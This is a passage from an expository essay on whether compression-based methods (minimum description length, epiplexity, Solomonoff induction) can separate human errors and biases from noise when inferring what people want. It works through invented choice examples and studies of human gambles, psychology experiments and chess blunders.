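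The choice of model class also affects what can count as noise. If the models are Hamming balls around correctly spelled texts, Anna's "smokign" is noise, because it differs from "smoking" in two places. Her correctly spelled account of buying cigarettes on a Friday is structure, whether or not she regrets the purchase.

*Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) uses a restricted class of models that can be computed in practice. For text, the models are codebooks in which each symbol stands for a sequence of neighbouring characters, and entries can contain other entries, much as phrases contain words. The method searches for the shortest total description, which consists of the codebook, a string that refers to it and a list of leftover characters. The score is the combined length of the codebook and the string.

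Mahon tested the method on the first 7,500 characters of ten Wikipedia articles in each of English, German and Irish. All three languages scored well above strings made from five English words in random order, and endlessly repeated strings scored very low. Random characters scored zero, although they had the longest total description. The structured part was about three times as long as the remainder in natural text but only about a twentieth as long in photographs, so the ratio was roughly 60 times as high for text.

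Mahon chose this class because it resembles the way people build sentences and recognise objects, and notes that many other classes would give short descriptions to data that look meaningless to people. One limit of the class is that if Anna often writes "my last one", the codebook can include that phrase but not her wish to quit, because the wish influences hundreds of messages that share no particular sequence of characters.

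### Limits on computing power

Another way to restrict the models is to limit their running time. Finzi and colleagues start from pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. With a 256-bit seed, a million bits of output have a description only slightly longer than the seed and the generator together. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore predict almost all of the output, but one with realistic computing power cannot search through 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so to that observer the output looks like a million bits of noise. An encrypted copy of Anna's messages would look like noise to the same observer for similar reasons.

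Their measure of structure, *epiplexity*, takes this into account. Let X be random data, such as a dataset drawn from some source, and let T be a time limit. Consider every program P that can both assign probabilities to data and generate samples within that limit. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The epiplexity is the length of P*, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the second term, the average code length of the data under P*. These correspond to the two parts of a two-part code, with a time limit on the model.

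Finzi and colleagues proved that when the time limit is polynomial, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their definitions require P to predict the data without knowing the seed. Limiting the running time of programs in the older definitions isn't enough, because the generator with its seed is a short, fast program for the pseudorandom string. The time limit also appears to exclude the models behind Epstein's objection, since listing the strings of a given complexity would take far too long. An efficient predictor can then use English grammar to shorten the code only if the grammar is in the model.

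More computing power usually moves bits from noise to structure, but it can also reduce the amount of structure. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of cells. One such rule, rule 54, produces shapes that travel and collide. Models with little computing power learned more about these shapes over time, so their epiplexity rose. Above a certain amount of computing power, simulating the rule step by step became more efficient overall, and epiplexity dropped abruptly.

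Similarly, a predictor with limited computing power might need to represent what Anna wants, while an unlimited one could simulate the physics of her brain. Finzi and colleagues suggest that simple physical laws might in principle account for natural data, but only with more computation than any real observer could perform. If so, wants may count as structure only for predictors with limited computing power, which include all language models.

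The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to add up, over a network's training curve, how much worse it predicted each new piece of data during training than the finished network does. If the loss averages 3.5 bits per token over a billion tokens and ends at 3.2, the estimate is 0.3 × 1 billion, or 300 million bits. This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more reliable method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to transmit those samples. It takes two to ten times as long and typically gives a result several times smaller, though the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

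The researchers compared web text, chess games and small images, using the more reliable method with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random, and even in web text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the information.

The results also depended on the order of the data. When the final position of each chess game came before the moves instead of after them, both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy rose. Networks trained on the position-first order were better at judging who was ahead in a position and about equally good at chess puzzles.

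Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, to estimate the epiplexity of large text datasets. With unlimited computing power for networks of this kind, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens is proportional to D¹⁻ᵝ, where β measures how quickly loss falls as training data grows. If β were 0.3, ten times as much text would contain about five times as much structure. On this estimate, the amount of structure in human text grows without limit as the sample grows, and regularities too rare to be worth describing in a small corpus become worth describing in a larger one.

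Researchers have still proved much less about epiplexity than these measurements suggest. Finzi and colleagues proved only that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with their length. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use epiplexity to choose training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) estimates the epiplexity of different kinds of data from loss curves and uses the estimates to choose between them.

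Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about, and does not guarantee that the structure will help with a particular task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports a related problem with an approximation to epiplexity that can serve as a training goal. The structure extracted under such a criterion is not necessarily useful. A regular pattern in Anna's lapses would add to the epiplexity of her messages just as a regular pattern in her wishes would.

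## Do human errors count as noise to a compressor?

In everyday speech, noise is whatever spoils a signal, so it seems natural to count people's mistakes as noise in the record of what they want. In a two-part code, noise is whatever the model's rules cannot shorten. Code length depends only on how well a predictor forecasts the data, and a mistake that recurs under recognisable conditions helps with that as much as a preference does. The line between structure and noise therefore runs between the predictable and the unpredictable. Anna's messages contain things that she wants, and things that she doesn't, on both sides of it:

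| | In line with what she wants | Against what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable (structure) | Her appointments with the doctor | The pack of cigarettes every Friday |
| Unpredictable (noise) | A single message in ten years about refusing life support | "smokign" |

Vereshchagin proved that independent noise ends up in the index. That theorem applies only to the bottom row, whether or not Anna would endorse what that row contains.

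### Ten thousand choices

In an invented example, a person makes 10,000 yes-or-no choices. A value rule that takes 1,000 bits to state gives the answer that the person's values favour in each situation. The person slips at random 5% of the time. A bias also reverses the rule's answer in the 10% of situations that share a recognisable feature.

Someone who already has the value rule needs to record only where the person departed from it. If departures occur at a rate e and follow no further pattern, each choice costs

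H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

In the 90% of situations without the bias, the person departs from the value rule 5% of the time. In the other 10%, they depart from it 95% of the time, because they follow it only when they slip. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%, and H(0.14) is about 0.584 bits, so the 10,000 choices take about 5,840 bits to encode. Adding a second rule that describes the bias leaves only the 5% of random slips, and the choices then take about 2,860 bits.

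| Rules in the model | Bits for the rules | Unexplained departures | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Value rule | 1,000 | 14% | 5,840 | 6,840 |
| Value rule and bias rule | 1,200 | 5% | 2,860 | 4,060 |

The table assumes that the bias rule takes 200 bits. The rule saves about 0.3 bits per choice, so it has saved more bits than it takes after about 670 choices, only about 67 of which involve the bias. Over the whole record, leaving the rule out would make the description nearly 2,800 bits longer, so the shortest description contains the bias in full. The slips stay in the noise part, although the model still has to include their rate.

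Suppose an assistant imitates the person by always giving the answer that is most probable under the full model. This removes the slips, so the assistant agrees with the person's values in 90% of situations, compared with 86% for the person. In the biased situations, though, the assistant follows the bias every time, whereas the person avoids it by accident one time in 20.

A compressor can also treat a real value as noise. Suppose the person has a further value that matters in only 0.1% of choices, or ten of the 10,000, where it reverses the value rule's answer. Without a rule for this value, the rate of unexplained departures rises from 5% to 5.09%, which adds only about 38 bits to the description. If the rule takes 200 bits, including it makes the description 162 bits longer, so the compressor drops it and the ten choices look like slips. Including the rule would shorten the description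 only after about 52,000 choices.

Code length depends on how often a value affects the data, but not on how much it matters to the person. Anna's message about life support may concern the most important decision anyone will ever make for her, yet a rule for it saves a few bits at most. A rule for her Friday habit saves more because the habit affects hundreds of messages.

Whether a compressor encodes a rare value depends largely on the size of the record. In the example, the rule for the rare value saves as many bits as it takes to state only after 52,000 choices, about 52 of which the value affects. A value that millions of people share appears far more often than that in a large body of text, so a compressor would include a rule for it even if each person mentions it rarely. The values most likely to be treated as noise are those that few people hold or that people hardly ever write about.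 A larger record also makes a compressor more likely to encode widespread biases.

### Why bias is worse than noise

Armstrong, who wrote *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* with Mindermann, argues that bias is a much more serious obstacle than noise to learning what people want. His example simplifies the anchoring experiment with social security numbers. A buyer values a cordless keyboard at $25, with random variation of about $5 either way. If someone first asks for the last two digits of the buyer's social security number, the buyer's valuation moves a quarter of the way from $25 towards that number.

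If the buyer's answers varied only randomly around the true valuation of $25, an observer could estimate that valuation to any accuracy by averaging enough of them. Anchoring shifts the average to about $31, because the random two-digit anchors average about 50, and collecting more answers does not remove this error.

Higher digits go with higher answers. The simplest explanation is still that the keyboard is worth $25 to the buyer and the rest is noise, but a compressor using that explanation has to encode the effect again for every answer. With Armstrong's figures, this takes about 0.8 bits more per answer than using an explanation that includes the anchoring formula, even with the best-fitting average and spread. If the formula takes 200 bits, including it makes the total description shorter after about 250 answers.

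At that point, two explanations fit equally well. One is that the buyer values the keyboard at $25 and the digits distort the answer. The other is that the buyer makes no systematic error, and the keyboard really is worth more to people with higher digits. Both contain the same formula and are about equally complex. A compressor has to include the pattern, but the data don't determine whether it is an error or part of what the buyer wants.

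One reply is to penalise complexity more heavily in the planner, the part of the model that holds the errors, than in the reward function. But people could equally have simple wants and complicated errors. Armstrong points out that some preferences are complex, such as tastes in cooking and music, so any such rule would also have to handle those cases.

### Measuring the predictable part

The size of the problem depends on how much human error follows a pattern. Economists have a way to estimate the predictable part of people's choices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that a theory can predict badly because it has missed a pattern or because the available information doesn't determine the outcome. To tell these apart, they compare the theory with a lookup table that predicts the typical answer people gave in each situation. With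 enough answers per situation, no rule that uses the same information can do noticeably better. They define a theory's completeness as

(naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lookup table's error),

where the naive error comes from a simple guess. A theory with a completeness of 100% has found everything that the available information can predict, and whatever error remains counts as noise.

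In their first application, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive guess, each lottery's average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. The lookup table reduced this to 65.58, so about 37% of the error was predictable. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows people to value an extra dollar less as they get richer but not to misjudge the odds. Its error was 99.67, a completeness of 11%. Cumulative prospect theory, a formula with four adjustable numbers, also allows people to distort probabilities. Its error was 67.38, a completeness of 95%. In the version that Fudenberg and colleagues fitted to the data, people treat a 5% chance as if it were about 10% and a 95% chance as if it were about 70%.

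The results for other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Theory | Predictable share of the naive error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Cumulative prospect theory | 37% | 95% |
| First move in games with no plainly bad option | Cognitive hierarchy | 38% | 68% |
| First move in games with one option far better against a random opponent | Cognitive hierarchy | 59% | 97% |
| Imitating a fair coin | Belief that flips balance out | 2% | 14% |

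Error here means squared error for the lotteries and the coin, and the share of wrong guesses for the games. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about an opponent. For every game in these data, the theory's prediction was the option with the best average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. People often play as if they had given no thought to the opponent's reasoning, and this shortcut is easy to predict.

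The coin task is close to a pure test of error. Participants made up strings of eight coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the researchers told them they would be paid only if a program could not confidently identify the strings as human-made. People tend to expect tails after a run of heads, but knowing the first seven flips removed only about 2% of the squared error in predicting the eighth.

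A compressor would still encode this pattern as part of the structure of the whole set, even though the bias is far too faint to notice in a single string. A table with just eight entries, one for each possible number of heads in the first seven flips, gave 59% of the achievable improvement. It saves only about 0.01 bits per string, but that adds up to roughly 230 bits over the 21,975 strings in the study. Storing the eight probabilities takes around 50 bits, at about six bits each.

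What counts as noise in these measurements also depends on the information available. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the lookup table's error on the other 45 fell to 55.45, so part of the apparent noise was a stable difference between people.

A theory may have high completeness because it has found the right pattern or because it is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends also measuring a theory's restrictiveness, which is how badly it fits made-up data, and suggests that completeness and restrictiveness tend to trade off. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends completeness to theories that spread probability over many prediction rules. Such a theory scores lower if it gives weight to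 rules that fit poorly.

In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) applies minimum description length (MDL) to models of human choice, combining fit and flexibility in a single number. That number is the code length of the data at the model's best-fitting settings, plus a penalty that grows with the range of datasets the model could have fitted. Cueva also defines a compression version of completeness, the share of the available compression that a model achieves.

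Counting a model's adjustable numbers is a poor guide to its penalty. In a simulated experiment with 50 lotteries, Cueva compared a version of expected utility with a model in which people value money correctly but distort probabilities. Both have two adjustable numbers, but their penalties were 2.7 and 7.4 bits, respectively. When expected utility had produced the data, two common statistical criteria that only count these numbers picked it in 48% of simulations, while MDL picked it in 99%.

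In Cueva's analyses of real data, the models that MDL selected included human biases, even though MDL penalizes flexibility. For the same Zurich lotteries, it selected fairly simple models with distorted probabilities over richer versions of prospect theory. In an experiment on choices between earlier and later payments, it selected hyperbolic discounting, the pattern behind Anna's reversals between Monday and Friday, over a more flexible model that fitted slightly better. The flexibility penalties in these analyses are much smaller than the 200 bits in the invented example, partly because they don't include the bits needed to state the formula itself.

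### Larger datasets and more flexible models

Fifty lotteries are too few to show many complicated patterns. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on 9,831 different pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks under constraints taken from psychological theories and relaxed those constraints step by step. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs for which a model correctly predicted the gamble most people chose.

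A network that could learn any utility function, but had to treat probabilities correctly, reached 81.4%. Allowing distorted probabilities raised the figure to 82.3%. A network with no constraints reached 84.8%, mainly because it could let the value of one gamble depend on the gamble beside it. Expected utility theory rules out this dependence because it can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

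On this measure, a model without distorted probabilities or context effects predicts most of what any model could, and adding them raises the score by 3.4 percentage points. The measure probably understates their importance, because it ignores any bias that changes how many people choose a gamble without changing which option the majority chooses. The learned utility function may also have captured some biases.

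The flexible networks also needed more data. On a dataset the size of earlier ones, the cumulative version of prospect theory predicted better than the original version, but with more data the original predicted better. This is what we would expect from the thresholds in the invented example.

Peterson and colleagues then built a more interpretable model, which selects between two utility functions and between two ways of distorting probabilities, depending on the gambles. It reached 84.2%. One of the utility functions weighs losses more heavily than gains, a well-known bias. But the model handles the plainest errors differently. When every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of the other, people sometimes still choose the worse gamble. The model predicts this choice with a fixed probability, whatever the other details of the gambles, much as the invented example treats random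 slips.

The written reasoning of a language model trained to predict people's choices between sums of money can include the names of biases. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) lists the mechanisms that appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning after this training, including framing, anchoring and the underweighting of small probabilities. The list also includes "majority illusion" and "social norms", which have no obvious connection with such a choice, so the list is weak evidence about what the model's predictions depend on.

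*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) extended the approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on Psych-101, a dataset of over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each person's session was written out as text. The resulting model predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

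Critics object mainly to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of thought and leads towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how far a match in behaviour can support conclusions about the processes behind it. The objection matters here because a system could predict people's errors perfectly without representing that they are errors or what the people were trying to do.

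Other critics suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. In some experiments, it kept much of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more widely with their own models, trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over chance by only about 16%. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague placeholders, predictions became worse than chance, so the models were using the content of the experiments.

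Oh and Gobet trained 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and found signs of a limit to how far such models can compress human choices. The eight models they compared most closely had average code lengths of 0.73 to 0.77 bits per choice, and their reproduction of Centaur fell in the same range. Further training on human choices reduced the code length of the smallest of these eight from 1.05 to 0.76 bits, but using a model with 23 times as many parameters reduced it by only another 0.03 bits. They interpret the limit as an estimate of how much of people's behaviour in these experiments is irreducibly random.

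The estimate may be too high. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit could come from the training method, and no participant appears in more than one experiment, so the models cannot learn how a person behaves across tasks. The same eight models also showed no ceiling on 18 new experiments, where they scored between 1.14 and 1.49 bits per choice and the largest model in each family did best.

They began with base models, which have been trained only to predict text, partly because Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that the later training used to make assistants makes a model match human behaviour less closely.

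### Predicting blunders in chess

None of these code lengths shows how many of the predictable choices were mistakes. Chess is more informative because the players' main goal is known and a computer can judge each move far better than they can. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, nine neural networks that predict human moves, each trained on 12 million online games between players of similar strength.

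The Maia networks predicted up to 53% of human moves, although a chess player has more than 30 legal moves on average. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched at most 41% of human moves, and Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players close in strength to those it had learned from, so it had learned what distinguishes weak players from strong ones, including their characteristic mistakes.

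Maia has the same basic design as Leela, which can go from random moves to superhuman strength in 12 million games of self-play. Maia was trained on the same number of games, but to predict the move a person would play. Letting Maia look ahead, which is how engines avoid mistakes, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, because correcting human errors makes its predictions of human moves worse.

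McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the moves in the test set were blunders, so guessing would be right half the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. At 71.7% accuracy, recording whether each move was a blunder takes about 0.86 bits instead of 1. Blunders are therefore partly predictable, but most of the uncertainty about whether a given move is a blunder remains.

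Groups of players were easier to predict. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. Grouping the players averages out some of their individual slips but not the difficulty of the position, which affects everyone.

Good moves were generally easier to predict than bad ones, as one would expect if there are more bad moves than good. But Maia still predicted large errors better than Leela did, and *Maia-2* (2024) reports further improvement at most levels of move quality. Chess games don't let researchers control how regular the errors are, but they can do so by planting errors in a network's training data.

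*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on teams of chess programs that is unrelated to the Centaur language model, checked Maia's moves for biases documented in people and found most of them. An exception was the human preference for advancing pieces over retreating them, since Maia did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did.

Predictions of human chess moves have kept improving. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of models on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia, from 2020, predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a larger model called Allie 55.7%, and their own Maia-3 57.1%. At least some of the moves that the 2020 model failed to predict therefore followed patterns it had not learned.

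Some of the remaining noise consists of personal habits. *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work in which adapting Maia to one player's games raised accuracy for that player by 4 to 5 percentage points. This took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the adapted network was often worse than the general one. Learning one person's peculiar habits requires a long record of that person, though habits that many players share can be learned from all their games together.

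McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg discarded moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock when they built Maia, to avoid situations in which "players are making random moves". Monroe and colleagues did the same for Maia-3 because they considered such moves noisier. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept these moves in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two nearly identical networks on 1.8 billion positions and gave only one of them information about the clock and the pace of recent moves.

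Giving the network clock information raised its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points overall, and by 2.5 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. The moves that earlier researchers had treated as noise were not especially hard to predict. With clock information, the network predicted 59% of moves in severe time trouble and 55% when players had plenty of time, although the positions in the two groups also differed.

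People blundered in 11.6% of the positions they reached in severe time trouble. In the same positions, the network with the clock blundered 11.4% of the time and the network without it 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first network false clock readings that showed plenty of time, its rate dropped to 9.0%. The clock therefore accounted for errors that a predictor without it could treat only as noise. However, these figures compare only how often people and networks blundered, and a network can match the human rate without choosing the same bad moves.

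## Would a stronger penalty on complexity leave the errors out?

In the invented example of 10,000 choices, the shortest description includes the person's bias because the bias rule saves far more bits than it takes to state. A heavier penalty on rules might change this. If each bit of the model counted as much as several bits of data, a compressor might keep the rule for the person's values and leave the bias in the noise part.

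A commenter who posts as Kaarel suggested in a 2026 exchange on the online forum LessWrong that a stronger penalty on complexity would leave the errors out. Kaarel started by noting that people can learn what a word means from someone who sometimes misapplies it. For example, a girl whose father mistakes foxes for dogs can still learn what a dog is. Solomonoff induction, given the father's answers, would learn to predict which animals he calls dogs, including foxes, when the girl wants to know which animals are dogs.

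### Charging more for the model

Ordinary MDL chooses the hypothesis H that minimises K(H) + L(D|H), where K(H) is the length of the program for H and L(D|H) is the code length of the data D under H. The proposal multiplies the first term by a number λ greater than 1:

λ·K(H) + L(D|H).

For pictures that the father has labelled, the hope is that the minimum will be a simple rule for recognising dogs, combined with a fixed probability that the label is wrong. If the rule didn't allow for wrong labels, the father's mistakes would have probability zero and therefore an infinite code length.

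In Solomonoff induction, setting λ to 2 would mean that each extra bit divides a program's weight by four instead of two.

Dividing the formula by λ gives K(H) + L(D|H)/λ, which has its minimum at the same hypothesis. Setting λ to 4 is therefore roughly the same as applying ordinary MDL to a quarter of the data, which justifies fewer rules.

### A hypothesis that contains all the others

Another participant in the exchange objected that a short hypothesis can avoid the penalty. The hypothesis is Solomonoff induction itself, written as a single program that averages over all programs. The factor λ multiplies only the length of this single program. The programs inside the average keep their usual weights, so the hypothesis learns the errors just as ordinary Solomonoff induction would.

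Suppose the averaging program is 500 bits long. For any program in the average, the averaging program encodes the 10,000 choices in at most the number of bits that program uses to encode them, plus that program's own length. The value and bias rules together take 1,200 bits and encode the choices in 2,860, so the averaging program encodes them in at most about 4,060. Its penalised total is then at most about 500λ + 4,060, which is smaller than the value rule's total of 1,000λ + 5,840 for every positive λ.

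The same thing can happen one bit at a time. Deleting the last bit of any program and averaging the predictions of the two possible completions gives a hypothesis that is one bit shorter. It gives the data at least half their previous probability, so the data take at most one more bit to encode. At λ = 1 this leaves the total unchanged, but at λ = 2 it saves a bit. Repeating it removes the program's content until little remains except the instructions for averaging. Kaarel accepts the objection for sequence prediction and had already noted this problem.

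Laplace's rule of succession is a small example of such a hypothesis. Its program contains no figure for the bent coin's bias, so a steeper penalty on the program's length would not stop the rule from learning the bias from the flips.

Requiring every program to halt excludes universal machines from the model part, but it doesn't solve the problem either. A short program can still compute an average over all programs up to some length by stopping each one after an enormous number of steps.

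Milovanov (2018), in *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning*, gives a related result for models that are sets of strings. If a random process first picks a set, with simpler sets more likely, and then picks a string from that set, each string's probability differs by at most a constant factor from what it would be if the process picked strings directly by their simplicity.

More generally, the predictions of an average don't show how the weight is divided among its hypotheses. If a third hypothesis is an equal mixture of hypotheses A and B, giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 produces the same predictions as giving A and B a weight of 1/2 each. *Cognitive Tech from Algorithmic Information Theory* concludes that it is easier to build a strong predictor of sequences than to understand its ontology, meaning the kinds of things its hypotheses are about.

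### Separate randomness for each input

Kaarel replied that the objection may fail when the task is to label separate inputs, such as pictures. A hypothesis is then a program that receives one picture and outputs a probability for each label. It never sees the other pictures or their labels. If it uses random bits, it has to draw new ones for every picture.

Deleting a bit from a program becomes much more expensive under this restriction. Let r stand for the missing bit, x₁ to xₙ for the inputs, and y₁ to yₙ for their labels. In sequence prediction, the hypothesis can average over whole records:

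P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over r of [p(y₁|x₁, r) × … × p(yₙ|xₙ, r)].

With separate randomness, it has to average again for each input:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = [average over r of p(y₁|x₁, r)] × … × [average over r of p(yₙ|xₙ, r)].

In the first case, the early labels show which value of r is right, so leaving out the bit adds at most one bit to the encoding of the whole record. In the second case, the program has to guess again every time. Suppose the missing bit determines the answer in ten of the situations, and the person otherwise departs from the rule only by random slips. Each of those ten choices then takes 1 bit to encode instead of 0.29, so deleting the bit lengthens the encoding by about 7 bits and no longer lowers the penalized total at λ = 2.

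Kaarel compared the simple rule with random flips to two alternatives. One learns every error, so it needs a much longer program. The other guesses at random, which needs almost no program but uses a full bit for each label. The simple rule can have the lowest total of the three for some values of λ.

Kaarel was "very much uncertain" about the reply and had not spent long looking for a proof. There might be a universal hypothesis for labelling tasks that nobody in the exchange had thought of, or some other problem. Kaarel also called the example somewhat cherry-picked. Kaarel hoped only that the penalty would work in some toy cases, and thought it very unlikely to come close to solving the philosophical problem.

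Algorithmic statistics doesn't settle this question, because its basic setting is a single string from an unrepeatable experiment. Vereshchagin and Shen list this among their simplifications and describe a big gap between their field and machine learning.

Text prediction resembles both cases. A language model predicts Anna's latest message from her earlier ones, as far back as its context window reaches. If the model stored one general procedure for learning a writer's habits, it could use that procedure to learn about her Friday cigarettes from the messages. It would not have to store the rule for her habit, so the penalty would not apply to that rule, however long it was. A bias that appears only once in each document is more like an error in labelling a picture, because the model cannot learn it from the document and has to store it in advance.

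### The penalty applied to the 10,000 choices

Even if separate randomness excludes universal hypotheses, the penalty still has to remove the right rule, which is the one describing the bias. In the example, each situation can be a separate input, and the hypotheses are the three sets of rules from the earlier calculation. The table gives their penalised totals, both for the original example and for a variant with a harder-to-describe bias, whose rule takes 2,000 bits instead of 200.

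| λ | No rules | Value rule | Value rule and 200-bit bias rule | Value rule and 2,000-bit bias rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,840 | 4,060 | 5,860 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 8,840 | 6,460 | 11,860 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,840 | 8,860 | 17,860 |
| 7 | 10,000 | 12,840 | 11,260 | 23,860 |

With the 200-bit bias rule, the model with only the value rule doesn't have the lowest total at any λ. The model with both rules has the lowest total until λ reaches about 5.95. Above that, the model with no rules does, so the penalty removes the person's values and the bias together.

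The proposal works with the 2,000-bit bias rule. The value rule alone has the lowest total when λ is between about 1.5 and 4.2, whereas ordinary MDL would have included the bias.

The two cases differ because of how many bits each rule saves per bit needed to state it. The value rule saves 4,160 bits and takes 1,000 to state, a ratio of 4.2. The bias rule saves a further 2,980 bits, so its ratio is 14.9 if it takes 200 bits to state and 1.5 if it takes 2,000. A penalty can remove the bias rule and keep the value rule only if the bias rule has the lower ratio, which here means it must be longer than about 720 bits.

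Ordinary MDL already leaves out a bias rule longer than 2,980 bits, because such a rule takes more bits than it saves. In this example, the steeper penalty therefore helps only with biases whose rules are between about 720 and 2,980 bits long.

Many well-known biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and anchoring, probably have much shorter rules than that. A bias rule can also refer to the value rule instead of repeating it, as in "reverse the answer when this feature is present". People's values probably take far more bits to describe. A bias with a short rule can still have a low ratio if it rarely affects what people do, but the biases that cause the most trouble are often simple and common.

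The penalty tends to exclude rare values. The value that affected only ten of the choices has a ratio of 0.19. In a record a hundred times as long, its ratio would be 19, high enough for ordinary MDL to include it, but the ratio of the 2,000-bit bias rule would be 149. Any λ large enough to remove that bias would also remove the rare value.

### Why λ has to grow with the data

A rule saves more bits in a longer record, so the values of λ that select the value rule alone rise with the number of choices. With 100,000 choices, they run from about 15 to 42 instead of 1.5 to 4.2, and with a million choices, from about 150 to 420. A compressor with λ fixed at 3 would leave out the 2,000-bit bias rule at first but include it after about 20,000 choices.

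Kaarel acknowledges that λ has to increase with the size of the dataset, and that in Bayesian terms this means a stronger prior for a larger dataset. A prior usually expresses what someone believed before seeing any data, so it would be odd for it to depend on how much data arrived later. Increasing λ in proportion to the data also gives up a main benefit of a large dataset, which is that it can reveal patterns too faint or complicated to detect in a small one.

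Someone also has to choose λ within the right range. With 10,000 choices, the predictor includes the 2,000-bit bias at λ = 1 and leaves out the values at λ = 5. An observer who already knew which rule described the bias could pick a λ in between, but an observer with only the choices would have no reason to prefer λ = 3 to λ = 1.

Kaarel tentatively suggests plotting the remaining uncertainty against the length of the hypothesis and looking for a point where the slope changes. With the 2,000-bit bias rule, the curve falls by about 4.2 bits for each bit of hypothesis up to 1,000 bits, and by about 1.5 afterwards. But the slope changes again at 3,000 bits, when the hypothesis includes both rules, and for a person with several values of differing importance, it would also change between one value and the next. With the 200-bit bias rule, the point for the value rule lies 1,790 bits above the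 straight line from no rules to both rules, so no λ selects it.

### Fixed limits on model size

A limit on model length can select hypotheses that no λ can. If the model may take at most 1,100 bits, the value rule is short enough, but adding the 200-bit bias rule would exceed the limit. Of the models in the original example that stay within the limit, the value rule by itself gives the shortest code for the data.

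This success depends on treating the value rule as indivisible. Suppose instead that it has ten parts of 100 bits, each covering a tenth of the situations. With a limit of 1,000 bits, a compressor could keep eight parts and use the remaining 200 bits for the bias rule. The choices covered by the eight parts would take about 2,290 bits and the other 2,000 choices a bit each, for a total of about 4,290. With the complete value rule and no bias rule, the choices would take 5,840 bits. The best model within the limit therefore omits a fifth of the person's values to make room for the bias.

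Kaarel also considered such a limit and worried that a badly chosen one would produce nonsense. The example shows that even a limit set to the exact length of the value rule can select the wrong model.

### Lossy compression as a way of removing noise

Lossy compression, which discards part of the data to save space, can also remove noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi extended the theory of the structure function to it. The method needs a measure of distortion, such as the number of pixels in which two black-and-white pictures differ. For each allowed amount of distortion, one looks for the simplest picture within that distance of the noisy original. A very simple picture differs too much from the original, while a very close one reproduces the noise. The best compromise minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the simpler picture and correct it into the original.

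Steven de Rooij and Vitányi tested the method with ordinary compression programs, on data that included a picture with randomly inverted pixels and a passage from Oscar Wilde with random typing errors. They reported that it removed noise well, though the search for simple approximations was slow. Such errors are random slips, like Anna's "smokign".

The method gives a different result for a bias. In the 10,000 choices, answers that follow only the value rule differ from the person's in about 1,400 places, while answers that follow both the value rule and the bias rule differ in about 500. As before, recording which places to correct takes about 5,840 bits in the first case and 2,860 in the second. The bias rule takes only 200 bits, so the method keeps it and produces a cleaned-up record that removes the slips but preserves the bias.

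A different measure of distortion could change this result. If the measure ignored differences in the biased situations, the simplest close approximation would no longer need the bias rule, but someone would first have to identify those situations.

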